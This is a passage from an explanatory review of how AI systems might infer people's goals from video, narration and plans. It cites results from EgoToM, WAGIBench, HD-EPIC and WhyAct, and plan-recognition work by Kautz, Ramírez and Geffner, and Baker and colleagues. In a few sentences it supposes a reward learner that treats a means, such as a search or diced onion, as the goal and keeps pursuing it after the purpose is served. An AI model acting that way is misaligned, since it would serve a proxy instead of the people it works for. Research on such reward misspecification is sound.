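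Adding 15 seconds of history lowered the average score by 6.4 points for Doubao, 5.9 for Qwen3.5-Plus and 3.6 for Molmo2-8B. The 1.75-point drop for Qwen3-VL-32B could be due to chance. The "why" scores also fell, by about 3 to 7 points, although one might expect earlier footage to improve those answers most.

However, every input contained exactly 16 frames, spread evenly over the footage. If the model sees only a one-second step, all 16 frames show that step. Adding the 15 seconds before it spreads the frames over 16 seconds, so only about one of them shows the step. The model gains some history but loses nearly all its detail about the step itself.

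The results for steps of different lengths suggest that this loss of detail explains most of the damage. The last column of the table is calculated from the even spacing of the frames.

| Length of the step | Average change with 15 seconds of history | Frames that still show the step |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | −10.5 | About 1 |
| 1 to 2 seconds | −6.5 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 0.0 | 2 to 3 |
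| 4 to 10 seconds | −0.7 | 3 to 6 |

With the longer steps, adding history did almost no harm but didn't help either. Pan and colleagues say their experiment can't show whether the earlier footage contained nothing the answers required or the models failed to use what it contained. They suggest keeping all the frames of the step, adding a separate set for the history, and testing this on steps that are ambiguous when seen alone.

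Another of their experiments gave the models less context, showing them only the last frame of each clip. Three of the four models scored 2.7 to 7.4 points higher with this frame than with the whole clip. Shuffling the frames of the whole clip reliably affected only one model, Molmo2-8B, which lost 2.4 points. So the models seem to rely mostly on a still picture of hands and objects just before the result, and little on how the hands got there. In the laboratory studies of reaching for a bottle, by contrast, the movement was the only evidence.

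I would not put much weight on the size of the last-frame advantage.

In the single-frame experiment, the four models scored 3 to 7.5 points lower on whole clips than they did in the history experiment on clips of the same steps shown without history. Only one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored higher on a single frame than on those clips from the history experiment. The two experiments prepared the frames in slightly different ways, which may have affected the scores as much as the number of frames.

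A system could also search earlier footage for moments relevant to the current one, instead of sampling frames sparsely from all of it. Nayak, Shaik and Wang (2026) tried something similar in *Belief-Aware VLM Model for Human-like Reasoning*, with a system that stores past moments and retrieves the ones most like the present. This raised its accuracy on questions about the HD-EPIC kitchen videos from 44.6% to 48.8%, but most of those questions are about things like ingredients, nutrition and movement, and few are about why people do what they do.

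### Seeing how the step turns out

Footage from after the clip should reveal more about a step's purpose than footage from before it, since a step usually serves something that happens later. Pan and colleagues tested this by changing where the clip stops. The table gives the average change for the four models on 508 steps.

| Where the clip stops | What | Why | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second earlier | −4.2 | −3.4 | −3.8 |
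| Once the result is visible | +7.8 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| After the next step has begun | +5.4 | +2.3 | +13.2 |

Seeing the result of a step mostly helps viewers identify the "what". A viewer who sees a bowl of diced onion knows that the person was dicing an onion rather than slicing it, but learns little about what the pieces are for. Even seeing the beginning of the next step, which nearly gives away the "next", adds only 2.3 points to the "why".

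Some reward learners take the last frame of a clip as the goal. Extending each clip to show the result clearly would help them identify the immediate goal more accurately, but would hardly help them infer the reason for it.

The extensions were short, though. They reached the end of one step and the start of another, so a cook might put down the knife and pick up the board. The experiment doesn't show what models would infer from footage that continued until the soup was served.

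### Five seconds or thirty

The goals in EgoToM extend further ahead, covering what the person does over the following minutes. Li and colleagues at Meta used five-minute clips from Ego4D, which has short sentences describing each action and when it happened. GPT-4 Turbo read all the sentences for a clip and picked a moment in the second half when the person moved on to something else. It then described the goal of everything the person did from that moment on.

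GPT-4 Turbo generated the wrong answers from only the sentences up to that moment, proposing other goals the person might have had. A test-taker watches video that stops at the same moment and chooses among three goals. Li and colleagues discarded questions that language models could reliably answer without any information about the clip, and checked the rest by hand. The benchmark has 351 questions about goals and similar numbers about what the person believed and what they did next.

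One of the filters removed the kind of goal that makes the onion clip hard to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo repeatedly proposed that the person was doing the activity for a class, tutorial, demonstration or competition, and Li and colleagues deleted these goals because they considered them unlikely. In the onion example, this would remove the cooking teacher's goal and quite possibly the trainee's.

The deletion makes sense for a multiple-choice test, where a wrong answer that everyone can dismiss is useless. But the remaining questions are mostly about which activity the person is doing. They don't test whether a viewer can tell someone making soup from someone teaching others to make it.

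Four people at Meta who didn't know the project answered some of the questions after watching either the last 5 or the last 30 seconds before the chosen moment. They got close to 90% of the goals right, compared with 33% for guessing. The longer video gave them almost no advantage. It sometimes led them to the right answer, but sometimes they abandoned a right answer they had chosen after 5 seconds.

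Scores were already near 90%, so the extra 25 seconds could have added at most about 10 points. People got 70% right on beliefs and 77% on next actions, which left more room for improvement, yet Li and colleagues found almost no gain overall. A test with four participants, who watched everything at one and a half times normal speed, could easily miss a small effect.

The result is still informative because the chosen moment always came at least two and a half minutes into a clip, so the questions could have depended heavily on what came before. People mostly didn't need those earlier minutes to answer. In everyday footage, the objects in view and a few seconds of action are usually enough to recognise the current activity.

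There are exceptions. In one of the paper's examples, the last frame fits all three goals, and only the earlier footage suggests that the person is collecting and organizing bundles of wheat.

Models benefited more from longer context, especially when they received it as text. Li and colleagues gave some models the sentences from Ego4D instead of the video, and these models became clearly more accurate as the number of sentences grew. Accuracy rose much less for models that received video, partly because the number of frames was again fixed, so the same number of frames had to cover a longer period.

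The text may have had another advantage, because the correct answers came from later sentences in the same running description and so shared the earlier sentences' choice of words and details. But a single frame was more useful than a single sentence, because the sentences leave out a lot of what is visible.

Most of the models scored more than 80% on goals when they had enough context, but these models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, are now several generations old. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) tested newer models on EgoToM but mostly gave them all the preceding video, so it adds little evidence on whether the length of the video matters.

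### Sound, apps and habits

WAGIBench tests other kinds of context. Veerabadran and colleagues, also at Meta, wrote 165 short scripts in which a wearer of smart glasses would want help from a digital assistant. They had 348 people act out the scripts in 3,477 recordings averaging 30 seconds. In one script, the wearer puts an object in the recycling bin and has a different item in front of them, and the goal is to look up whether that item is recyclable.

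Each recording comes with four kinds of information:

- the video;
- a transcript of anything people said;
- the contents of seven phone apps, such as the calendar and messages;
- a personal history of up to five earlier recordings by the same person, with the request that followed each one.

A language model wrote the synthetic app contents around the script's cue, if it had one, and filled the rest with unrelated entries. The models received the history as text captions because the videos would have been too long.

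Veerabadran and colleagues compared the models' answers with and without each kind of extra information (sound, app data and history), on recordings for which it was relevant. All three helped, and sound helped the most. The largest gains were 35% on multiple-choice questions and 30% when the models had to write the goal themselves.

App data and history may have helped less because most of their contents had nothing to do with the goal. The researchers tested this by removing the irrelevant entries. Scores rose by up to a further 12% with only the relevant app data, and by at most 5.6% with only the relevant earlier recording. The larger models gained less, which suggests that they were already better at ignoring irrelevant material.

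The paper's examples show how these sources differ. In one recording, someone goes through a list of tasks. From the video alone, a model guessed that they wanted relaxing music. With the transcript, in which they say they aren't sure how to file their taxes, the model correctly predicted that they would search for how to do so. In another example, a person's calendar contains several trips to the cinema, and they have just watched a trailer for *Inside Out 2*. The model identified which film to look up only when it had the app data.

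History is more like a record of habits. In one example, a person prepares for bed. From the video alone, the model suggested a search for lamp designs. When it also had a history showing that the same person had asked for white noise on an earlier evening, it suggested a relaxation exercise, which the scoring model accepted. The model could have got this right by matching one bedtime with another, without inferring that the person wanted to sleep. That match would help little on an evening when the person wanted to stay awake.

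Models also ignored useful context when something in the picture was more striking. In one case, a person wanted to find information about applying to university, and their calendar listed an application deadline. The model suggested Christmas tree decorations because there was a tree in the background, even when the deadline was the only app data left.

People chose correctly between similar goals 93% of the time, while the best model in the comparison did so 84% of the time. When the wrong options were very different from the right one, the figures were 97% and 91%. The researchers tested people only on recordings where video and sound were enough, because the app data and histories were too complicated to read in the test. Nobody knows how much people would gain from that extra information. On the full set, GPT-4.1 was the best model at writing the goal without options, scoring 55 out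 of 100. It dates from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

The goals in WAGIBench are requests to an assistant. About two thirds are searches, and others include setting a timer, switching off a lamp or adding bread to a shopping list. These requests are themselves means to other ends. Somebody who looks for a laundromat wants clean clothes, and somebody who looks up recycling rules may want to help the environment or avoid a fine. An assistant can run the search without knowing its purpose. But a system that took the search as its reward might keep looking up laundromats after the clothes were clean, which is the same problem as taking the diced onion as the reward.

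### Recordings of days and months

Thirty seconds is still very short compared with the average recipe in HD-EPIC, which takes five hours, let alone people's plans for a week. Much longer recordings now exist. For *EgoLife* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), six people lived together for a week and wore camera glasses for about eight hours a day while they prepared an Earth Day celebration.

Such a recording could link a small step to a goal reached days later. If someone buys paint on Tuesday and hangs a banner on Saturday, a system that has the whole week's recording can connect the two. The purpose of much of what the participants did is also known, though this is because the organisers set the shared project.

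EgoLife's questions cover objects, past events, habits, relationships and tasks. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, a language model produced the correct answers from captions. *EgoSelf* (2026) reports average scores of roughly 31% to 41% for several models. Its own system builds a record of a person's interactions from 30-second clips and learns their habits from that record. This system had the highest average and scored 44% on habits and 41% on tasks. The scores measure both recall and inference, because a model can't explain a purchase it can't find.

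*TeleEgo* (2025) recorded five people over three days as they followed predefined scenarios, to test memory and task tracking. *EgoMonth* (2026) recorded people's own routines over 20 to 120 days, and its questions concern rare events, long-term patterns of behaviour and connections between days. Recordings this long can include the exam that a student was studying for, or the hundredth day after 99 boring ones, but a model can answer a question about when something happened without working out why the person did it.

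### Which context helps with which goal

As with the tub of ready-chopped onion, extra footage helps reveal the purpose only if it shows something that would be less likely under a different purpose. The value of context therefore depends on the level of the goal being inferred.

Seeing the next second or two helps identify the immediate goal, because dicing and slicing produce different results. People rarely need more than a few seconds to identify the current activity, since the pots, tools and ingredients in view already rule out most alternatives, and another half minute in the same kitchen tends to show more of the same. Models benefit more from extra context at this level, at least when it is given as text, and the tests with video haven't fairly measured whether they can use it.

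For a specific request, speech was the best context because the people in the examples more or less said what they needed. Information from outside the recording was the next best.

None of the three benchmarks tests the wider purposes that distinguish the soup maker from the teacher or the trainee. EgoIntent's instructions rule out guessing that far, EgoToM removed many of the alternatives, and WAGIBench goes no further than the request. The evidence gives no reason to expect that longer kitchen footage alone would settle these cases. A wider shot would show the teacher's pupil, but footage of the cooking might never show a guest who is coming the next day. The cook's calendar could well list that guest.

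## What narration says about why people act

The cook could also mention the guest. Many video collections come with **narration**, words spoken or written about the recording, and a learner with narration may not need to work out the purpose from the picture.

How much narration helps us understand why people act depends on who produced it. An annotator describing a stranger's video knows no more about the stranger's reasons than any other viewer. A presenter in an instructional video knows the reasons but talks in order to teach. Only people who explain their own actions tell us directly why they acted.

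### Describing a video over the phone

Annotators wrote the captions in Ego4D, which several reward learners train on. A typical caption is "C opens the drawer", where C is the person wearing the camera. *HierVL* (Ashutosh, Girdhar and colleagues, 2023) describes how the annotators worked. They first watched five minutes of video and summed up the activity and the surroundings in one to three sentences. Then they described everything that happened, as if to a friend on the phone who couldn't see the video. They wrote 13.2 sentences per minute on average, 3.85 million in all.

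These instructions are to describe what is visible, so the captions mostly leave out reasons. The summaries describe the whole activity. In one example, the captions are "he cleans the painting brush" and "he rubs the excess paint", and the summary is that he was painting in a drawing room.

HierVL trains on both captions and summaries. Like LIV, it learns embeddings that match clips with their captions. It also combines the embeddings of 16 clips spread over a longer video and moves the result towards the embedding of the video's summary. Ashutosh and colleagues say that the captions capture what is happening and the summaries capture why. They used five-option questions to compare HierVL with a similar model trained only on captions.

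| Task (guessing gives 20%) | Captions only | HierVL |
|---|---|---|
| Match a summary to the right long video | 89.0% | 95.4% |
| Find the version of a video with its clips in the right order | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Match a caption to a clip, options from different videos | 90.1% | 90.5% |
| Match a caption to a clip, options from the same video | 54.0% | 52.4% |

The summaries helped with long videos and made little difference to single clips. The gain on long videos was modest because a model never trained on summaries already found the right video 89% of the time. Most of what an annotator puts in a summary seems to follow from the individual steps.

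HierVL still links steps to the goal they serve, which LIV did not. Its training would draw the embeddings of both "peel onion" and "dice onion" towards that of "he makes soup". Ashutosh and colleagues show an example in which different steps from two bread-making videos ended up with similar embeddings.

But similarity doesn't show which steps help make the soup. If the cook answers the phone halfway through, one of the 16 clips may show the call, and training then moves that clip closer to "he makes soup" as well. *What Changed and What Could Have Changed?* (2025) still builds on this two-level training, so the problem isn't limited to one old model.

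### Talking to an audience

The best-known collection of video narration is *HowTo100M* (Miech, Zhukov and colleagues, 2019). It has more than 100 million clips, cut from about 1.2 million YouTube videos on some 23,000 tasks. Each clip's caption is what the presenter was saying at the time.

Miech and colleagues found the HowTo100M videos by searching for tasks by name, so a clip of chopping comes with a task such as making onion soup. The task is a much better clue to the purpose than "C chops the onion". However, the presenter is cooking to show others how. The teacher in the onion example has the same purpose, which EgoToM's designers removed from their test as unlikely. In HowTo100M this purpose is normal, so a learner that took the soup as the presenter's end would usually be wrong about the presenter, though right about most people who follow the recipe.

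The narration also often doesn't match the picture. Miech and colleagues checked 400 clips by hand and could see at least one of the objects or actions the presenter mentioned in only about half of them. A presenter might rinse a pan while explaining why the onions have to be dry. A learner that pairs each sentence with the picture at that moment would treat the explanation as the reason for rinsing the pan.

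Lifestyle vlogs, in which people film their daily routines, are closer to ordinary life. *WhyAct* (Ignat, Castro and colleagues, 2021) uses 1,077 clips from five YouTube channels to test whether a program can identify people's reasons for their actions. The clips cover 24 actions, such as cleaning, writing and eating. Each action has a list of possible reasons, taken mostly from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, with some added by annotators.

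The reasons for cleaning include removing dirt, disliking dirt, getting rid of clutter and expecting company. Removing dirt is the immediate result of cleaning, while expecting company explains why someone wants that result. So vlogs sometimes include the wider purpose that kitchen footage leaves out.

Most transcripts mainly described the action, so Ignat and colleagues kept only passages with a word such as "because" or "since" within 15 words of the action verb. They also dropped clips with little movement, because these tended to show someone sitting in front of the camera and talking about their routine. They removed the verb "jump" after annotators pointed out that the vloggers mostly used it figuratively.

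Three annotators chose the reasons that each clip mentioned or showed, and the majority decided, but nobody asked the vloggers for their reasons. The annotators could identify the reasons from the speech alone in 496 clips, from the picture alone in 55, and from both together in 423. They didn't agree on the source in the other 103. Speech was clearly important, but the selection of clips favoured it, since every clip had to contain a word like "because".

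The programs did badly. The researchers scored them from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines the share of the correct reasons that a program finds with the share of its choices that are correct.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Language model with the transcript | 43.6 |
| The same model with transcript and video | 41.1 |
| Always choose the most common reason for the action | 40.6 |

The best method found 87% of the correct reasons, but only 31% of its choices were correct. About a third of the listed reasons were correct, so it was choosing nearly all of them. Always choosing the most common reason is a slightly unfair comparison, because it uses the test answers to identify that reason. The models date from 2021, and current language models would probably do much better, especially where the vlogger states the reason outright.

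### Cooks explain their own actions

In HD-EPIC, the explanations come from the people who acted. Participants watched their own videos, paused whenever they noticed an action, and said what they had done. The researchers also asked them to say how and why they did it, where relevant. Recording, reviewing and narrating took each participant about 50 hours.

Perrett and colleagues had three speech-recognition models transcribe the narration, and people checked the results against the audio. Annotators then marked when each of the 59,454 actions started and ended. The researchers used grammar software and hand-written rules to separate the reasons from the rest, after finding that language models too often invented things. They extracted a description of how the action was done from 16,004 narrations and a reason from 11,540, or about 19%.

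The paper gives five examples of these reasons.

| What the participant did | Reason they gave |
|---|---|
| Moved a stack of plates to the right hand | To turn off the tap with the left hand |
| Pushed a bag of potatoes along the fridge shelf | To be able to close the fridge |
| Picked up two pieces of lemon | To weigh them |
| Shook a foil wrapper | To make sure it was empty |
| Brushed onion skin off the chopping board | To avoid eating it by accident |

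Each of the first three reasons is the next thing the participant did or wanted to do, and the fourth is an immediate result. None mentions the dish. A learner could have found out about the tap, the fridge and the scales by watching for a few more seconds.

Unlike the other four reasons, avoiding onion skin concerns an outcome that no amount of extra footage would show, because nobody eats any skin if all goes well. It is also the only reason that comes close to something a person might care about for its own sake.

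These examples illustrate how the software divides up a sentence, so they may not be typical. But the method encourages short-range reasons. The participants were explaining actions that last two seconds on average, and if someone asks why you moved the plates, "to turn off the tap" is a more useful answer than "to make dinner". Like Anscombe's pumper, the participants could have answered truthfully at any level, but nobody asked the second "why?" that a longer reply would have needed.

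### Choosing among five reasons

Perrett and colleagues turned the reasons into a multiple-choice test. A model receives the clip of an action and picks the best description of why the person did it. The correct answer is the participant's own reason. At least two of the four wrong answers are reasons participants gave for the same kind of action on other occasions. If there aren't enough of these, the rest come from actions with the same verb. The researchers removed wrong answers that overlapped too much with the correct one and checked the remaining questions by hand.

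This design suits the problem of means and ends well. All the options are real reasons, and most fit the action equally well in general, so a model has to work out which one applies in the particular case. Without the video, two language models got about 22% right, barely better than guessing.

Teams have since competed on the whole HD-EPIC question set. *Optimizing Multimodal LLMs for Egocentric Video Understanding* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the 2025 challenge that used a small model trained further on kitchen videos. *Semantic and Visual Evidence for Efficient Long-Video Reasoning* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 entry that used Gemini 3.1 Pro. This system first writes a structured account of each long video and builds a searchable record of the objects in it. It then gives the model the relevant frames, the relevant text, or both, depending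 on the type of question.

| System | Correct on "why" (guessing gives 20%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, without the video | 21.6% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 32.2% |
| LongVA | 37.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-Video | 51.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | 75.4% |

The jump to 75.4% is large, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that part of their overall gain comes from a stronger underlying model, and they don't report what that model scores on its own. *EgoAdapt* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a small open model, which correctly answered 64.0% of all questions about actions (what, how, why and when), compared with an average of 65.4% for Xu and colleagues. People scored 92.5% in this category, but that figure is based on 80 questions, only 20 of them about reasons.

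General knowledge about objects doesn't seem to help much. In another 2025 entry, *From Pixels to Graphs*, Taluzzi, Gesualdi and colleagues gave a model facts from ConceptNet, such as that cupboards are for storing dishes. Its accuracy on questions about actions was 47.9% with these facts and 48.1% without. Perhaps the model already knew them, and in any case, knowing what cupboards are for doesn't explain why a particular person opened one.

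Perrett and colleagues also tried replacing the video with the participants' full narration, which raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on actions from 39.6% to 63.6%. The correct answers to the "why" questions came from the same narration, so the model could presumably find many of them in the text. The gain therefore doesn't show that words reveal purposes better than video does.

### What the preparation was for

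A learner may be able to infer more about ends from HD-EPIC's recipe labels than from the stated reasons. Participants supplied the recipes they had followed, with any changes, and marked when they carried out each step. The labels link about 93% of these steps to their preparation.

These links can connect actions that are far apart in time. Someone might take out a chopping board, stir a sauce for another dish, and only then chop the tomato. The label links the board to the tomato, whereas a learner relying on timing alone would link it to the sauce. The tomato step belongs to a named recipe, so a learner can follow a chain from the board to the tomato to the dish, although no participant ever said "I'm getting the board out to make dinner".

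One type of question tests whether models can work out these links. The model is given a recipe step and must pick the time in the video when the participant prepared for it. The wrong answers are times when the participant prepared for other steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 35% right, Yang and colleagues' system 50% and Xu and colleagues' system 78%. So by 2026 a system could usually pick out the preparation for a step if it was told what the step was.

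The labels include no goal beyond completing the recipe. They don't include whom the dish was for, and a trainee who followed a recipe for practice would get the same labels as someone who was hungry.

### What goes without saying

About four in five of the narrated actions in HD-EPIC have no extracted reason. The extraction rules may have missed some, since WhyAct found that people often give a reason without any word like "because", for example by remarking on how dirty something is and then saying they should clean it. But HD-EPIC's participants were supposed to give reasons only when relevant, and the reason for most kitchen actions, such as turning on the tap to get water, is too obvious to mention.

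If people mostly explain what is unusual, the reasons they state are a biased sample of all reasons, and a learner that counted them would overestimate how common unusual purposes are.

Silence is also evidence of purpose, though fairly weak. Suppose that half of all trainees would mention that they are practising, but only one in ten people making soup would mention the soup. Silence from someone chopping an onion is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if they are making soup as if they are practising. To use this evidence, a learner would need an estimate of how often people mention each kind of purpose, and narration alone can't provide one.

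### Reasons made up afterwards

Even a reason that someone states clearly may be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, gives the classic evidence. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

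Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause, much as an observer would. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found something similar when they asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive and then secretly handed them the photograph they hadn't chosen. Most people didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

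Critics accepted many of these findings but thought the conclusion too broad. Smith and Miller (1978) argued that researchers should ask when people can report accurately, rather than whether they can. Ericsson and Simon (1980) answered that people report most reliably when they say what they are thinking during a task, and less reliably when they explain themselves later. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment but first helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. Most participants then noticed the swap.

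By these standards, HD-EPIC's narration has a weakness, because participants explained their actions afterwards. Watching the video must have helped them remember, but it also gave them the same evidence a stranger would use to invent a reason. Perrett and colleagues had no record made during the action to check the reasons against. Vloggers have the added problem that they narrate for an audience, and Ignat and colleagues note that vlogs mostly present ideal routines.

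This hardly matters for most of the sample reasons. If someone says they moved the plates to turn off the tap, the next few seconds of video will show whether they turned it off. Wider purposes are harder to check, but Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own plans better than observers do. A cook who says the onion is for tomorrow's guest is reporting a plan, and is probably right.

Narration is less reliable when it explains why someone chose one means over another. Suppose the cook doesn't use the tub of ready-chopped onion and later says that fresh onion tastes better. That may be the reason, or the cook may not have considered the tub because it was behind the kettle. A learner that treated the explanation as true would infer that the cook cares about using fresh onion, and might keep chopping onions for someone who would have been happy with the tub.

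## Inferring ends from plans

When the cook doesn't mention what the onion is for, a learner can still use knowledge of cooking. Chopped onion goes into soup, salad and curry, and each dish has other steps that the cook may have already taken or may take next. **Plan recognition** is the task of inferring which plan, and so which end, a set of observed actions belongs to. Researchers worked on it for decades before anyone trained a reward learner on video. Their methods differ a good deal in what can count as an end.

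### A gun and a trip to the bank

*A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) develops a theory that Kautz had outlined with James Allen five years earlier. It covers keyhole recognition, in which the observer can't assume that the person is trying to make their intentions clear, as when someone makes dinner with a camera on their head. Instructional videos don't fit this definition because presenters arrange their actions so that viewers can follow them.

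The system's knowledge is an event hierarchy, which lists the things people do and the steps in each. Kautz gives a very small example.

| End event | Steps |
|---|---|
| Go hiking | Go to the woods |
| Hunt | Get a gun, go to the woods |
| Rob a bank | Get a gun, go to the bank |
| Cash a cheque | Go to the bank |

Kautz defines an End event as one that isn't a step in any other event. Suppose the system learns that someone has got a gun. The hierarchy implies that hunters get guns, but not that people who get guns are hunters, so the system can't yet infer an End event. Kautz therefore assumes that the hierarchy is complete. Getting a gun must then be a step in one of the hierarchy's events, so the person is either hunting or robbing a bank.

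Next, the person goes to the bank, which is a step in cashing a cheque or in a robbery. The two observations could belong to separate plans, but Kautz's rule is to assume as few End events as possible. A single robbery explains both, so the system infers that the person is robbing the bank. If robbery has already been ruled out, the smallest explanation has two End events, hunting and cashing a cheque.

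The rule ignores how common each activity is. Suppose 500 people in a town get a gun to go hunting for every one who gets a gun to rob a bank, and one hunter in 50 stops at the bank on the way. Then for every robber, ten hunters get a gun and go to the bank. The probability that someone who does both is a robber is only about 9%, but the system still infers a robbery. Kautz accepts that his theory can't treat some plans as more likely than others, and calls the ability to do so a major strength of probabilistic methods.

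In his kitchen example, an observer learns that a cook is making noodles. The hierarchy contains only one use for noodles, a pasta dish, so the observer can predict that the cook will boil water. If the observer also knows that the cook won't make Alfredo sauce, perhaps because there is no cream, the dish must be spaghetti with either marinara sauce or pesto. The cook then makes marinara sauce, which could go with spaghetti or chicken. Spaghetti marinara explains both observations with one dish, so the system infers that the cook is making it. That inference would be wrong if the cook were making two dishes, spaghetti with pesto and chicken marinara, and Perrett and colleagues found that people often prepare several dishes at once.

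### Ends by decree

If the designer enters chopping an onion as a step in making soup and salad, Kautz's system can never infer that chopping is the end, because its definitions don't allow an End event to be a step in anything else. This prevents the system from mistaking diced onion for the goal, but the restriction is built in and doesn't depend on what the cook does.

The designer also has to decide where every other chain of purposes stops. If making soup is an End event, it can't be a step in entertaining a guest or giving a cooking lesson. If the designer makes it a step in a lesson, it is no longer an End event for anyone, and the hierarchy needs a larger event, such as having dinner, to explain what ordinary cooks are doing. Kautz concedes that End events may be hard to define in general, and suggests that "stay alive" may be the only one.

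The system also recognises only the plans in its hierarchy. If nobody has entered "practise knife skills", it will conclude that the trainee is making one of the listed dishes. Kautz recommends the approach for stereotypical behaviour, where a designer can list in advance all the ways of achieving a goal.

The theory starts from descriptions such as "make marinara sauce", but Kautz points out that a human observer isn't given these directly. The observer has to infer from the movements of John's hands that he is rolling out dough for pasta. Vision-language models can now supply such descriptions, though not yet as reliably as people.

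### Two plans for every goal

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), do not use a library of plans. They give a planning program a list of possible goals, a prior probability for each, and the rules of the setting, which state what each action requires, changes and costs. The program then computes the plans.

For every goal, the planner looks for two plans. One is the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other is the cheapest plan that doesn't. The observations are good evidence for a goal if leaving them out would make it much more expensive:

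P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(cost of G with O − cost of G without O)))

G is the goal and O is the sequence of observed actions. As in the softmax rule, a larger β means people follow the most efficient plan more closely. The learner then multiplies the result by the goal's prior probability and rescales, as in the Bayesian formula for clips.

Suppose that every action has a reward of −1, that β is 1, and that a learner considers three goals equally likely. It then observes someone taking an onion from the fridge. If the goal is to make soup, the person needs 6 actions with this onion and 9 without it, because they would have to find and prepare something else. The probability of taking the onion is therefore 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.953. If the goal is to tidy the fridge, the person needs 5 actions whether or not they take the onion out, so the probability is 0.5. If the goal is to have a chopped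 onion, the probability is 1, because there is no other onion in the kitchen.

| Possible goal | Cost with the onion | Cost without it | P(O given G) | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make soup | 6 | 9 | 0.953 | 0.39 |
| Tidy the fridge | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Have a chopped onion | 2 | Impossible | 1 | 0.41 |

The means, chopped onion, comes out slightly more probable than the soup. With equal priors, the soup can't come out ahead whatever the other numbers are, because a goal that requires the observed action gives that action a probability of 1, the maximum. The soup ties only if it is also impossible without the onion.

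Ramírez and Geffner know that another goal can outrank the true one in this way. They call such a goal a perfect predictor of the observations and consider the result "entirely reasonable". It is reasonable as a statement about evidence, because someone who wants a chopped onion will certainly take the onion, while someone who wants soup might use leeks. But hardly anyone wants only a chopped onion, and the learner can get this information only from its priors. If its priors made soup ten times as likely as a chopped onion, soup would still be about 9.5 times as likely after the observations.

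Watching the person chop the onion changes nothing, since both goals need it chopped. The ranking changes once the person does something that the means doesn't require, such as putting the pieces into a pot. Getting a chopped onion now takes 3 actions with everything the learner has observed and 2 without the pot, so its probability falls to 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. If soup still takes 6 or 9 actions, its probability stays at 0.953, and it leads by about 3.5 to 1. A clip that ends with the diced onion on the board leaves out the action that changes the ranking.

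The formula doesn't distinguish means from ends. In planning, a goal is a condition that a plan should make true, so "the onion is chopped" can be a goal just as "the soup is ready" can. Developers can leave chopped onion off the list of goals, but then they are decreeing what counts as an end, as Kautz did. Like the formula for clips, this one can't separate two ends that need the same actions, such as soup for tonight and soup for tomorrow's guest.

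One of Ramírez and Geffner's tests used a simulated kitchen with three possible goals: breakfast, lunch and dinner. The observations were actions such as taking an object or using an appliance, sampled from longer plans. Given about one action from an 11-action plan, the method ranked the true goal first, or tied for first, in 88% of problems. Given half the actions, it always did. This is a good result, since on average only about 1.3 goals ranked first. But a program had generated the plans, and the possible goals included only whole meals, with none of the steps towards them.

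### Aliens in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason about goals in a similar way. **Inverse planning** is their name for Bayesian inference that uses a model of how people plan to infer goals from actions. They showed participants animations of dots moving through simple mazes and told them the dots were intelligent aliens.

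The study compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple rule of thumb. In the first version, the alien has one fixed goal, so a detour can only be a mistake. In the second, the alien may change its goal at any step. In the third, it may visit one other place, a subgoal, on the way to its final goal. Under the rule of thumb, the alien's goal is whatever it just moved towards, regardless of its earlier moves.

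In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations that stopped partway and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked places. In the second, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged where the alien had been heading at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien travel to a goal up to four times, and after each trip they predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and people's, where 1 is a perfect match.

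| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because an alien's latest move usually points towards its goal. It failed when the alien's earlier moves were also informative. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a shortcut to place B. When the alien walked around the wall instead, participants rated place A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest moves fitted both equally well. An alien heading for B would have used the gap, just as a cook who only wanted soup would probably have used the tub of ready-chopped onion.

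The models with changing goals did best in the second experiment, but the instructions may have contributed. Baker and colleagues had told participants that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go.

These correlations measure agreement with people, not accuracy. The models also started with the full map and the cost of each move, and they assumed that the alien could see everything and that its moves always worked. In the first two experiments, they also had the three possible goals. Participants knew most of this from the instructions or could take it for granted, but a system watching a stranger's kitchen would have to find out much of it.

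### Errands are not means

The third experiment concerns subgoals, so it seems the closest to the onion problem. Baker and colleagues note that a complex goal can always be made to fit someone's behaviour better than a simple one. If someone wanders slightly on the way home, an observer could invent a separate purpose for every turn. Bayesian inference limits this by giving complex goals a lower prior, so an extra subgoal has to explain enough of the behaviour to outweigh its lower prior.

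Both the model and the participants inferred a subgoal mainly from the size of the detour and from whether the alien passed through the same place from different starting points. The paper compares the alien to someone who usually stops somewhere on the way home from work. If they also go there when coming from the doctor's, they probably intend to visit the place.

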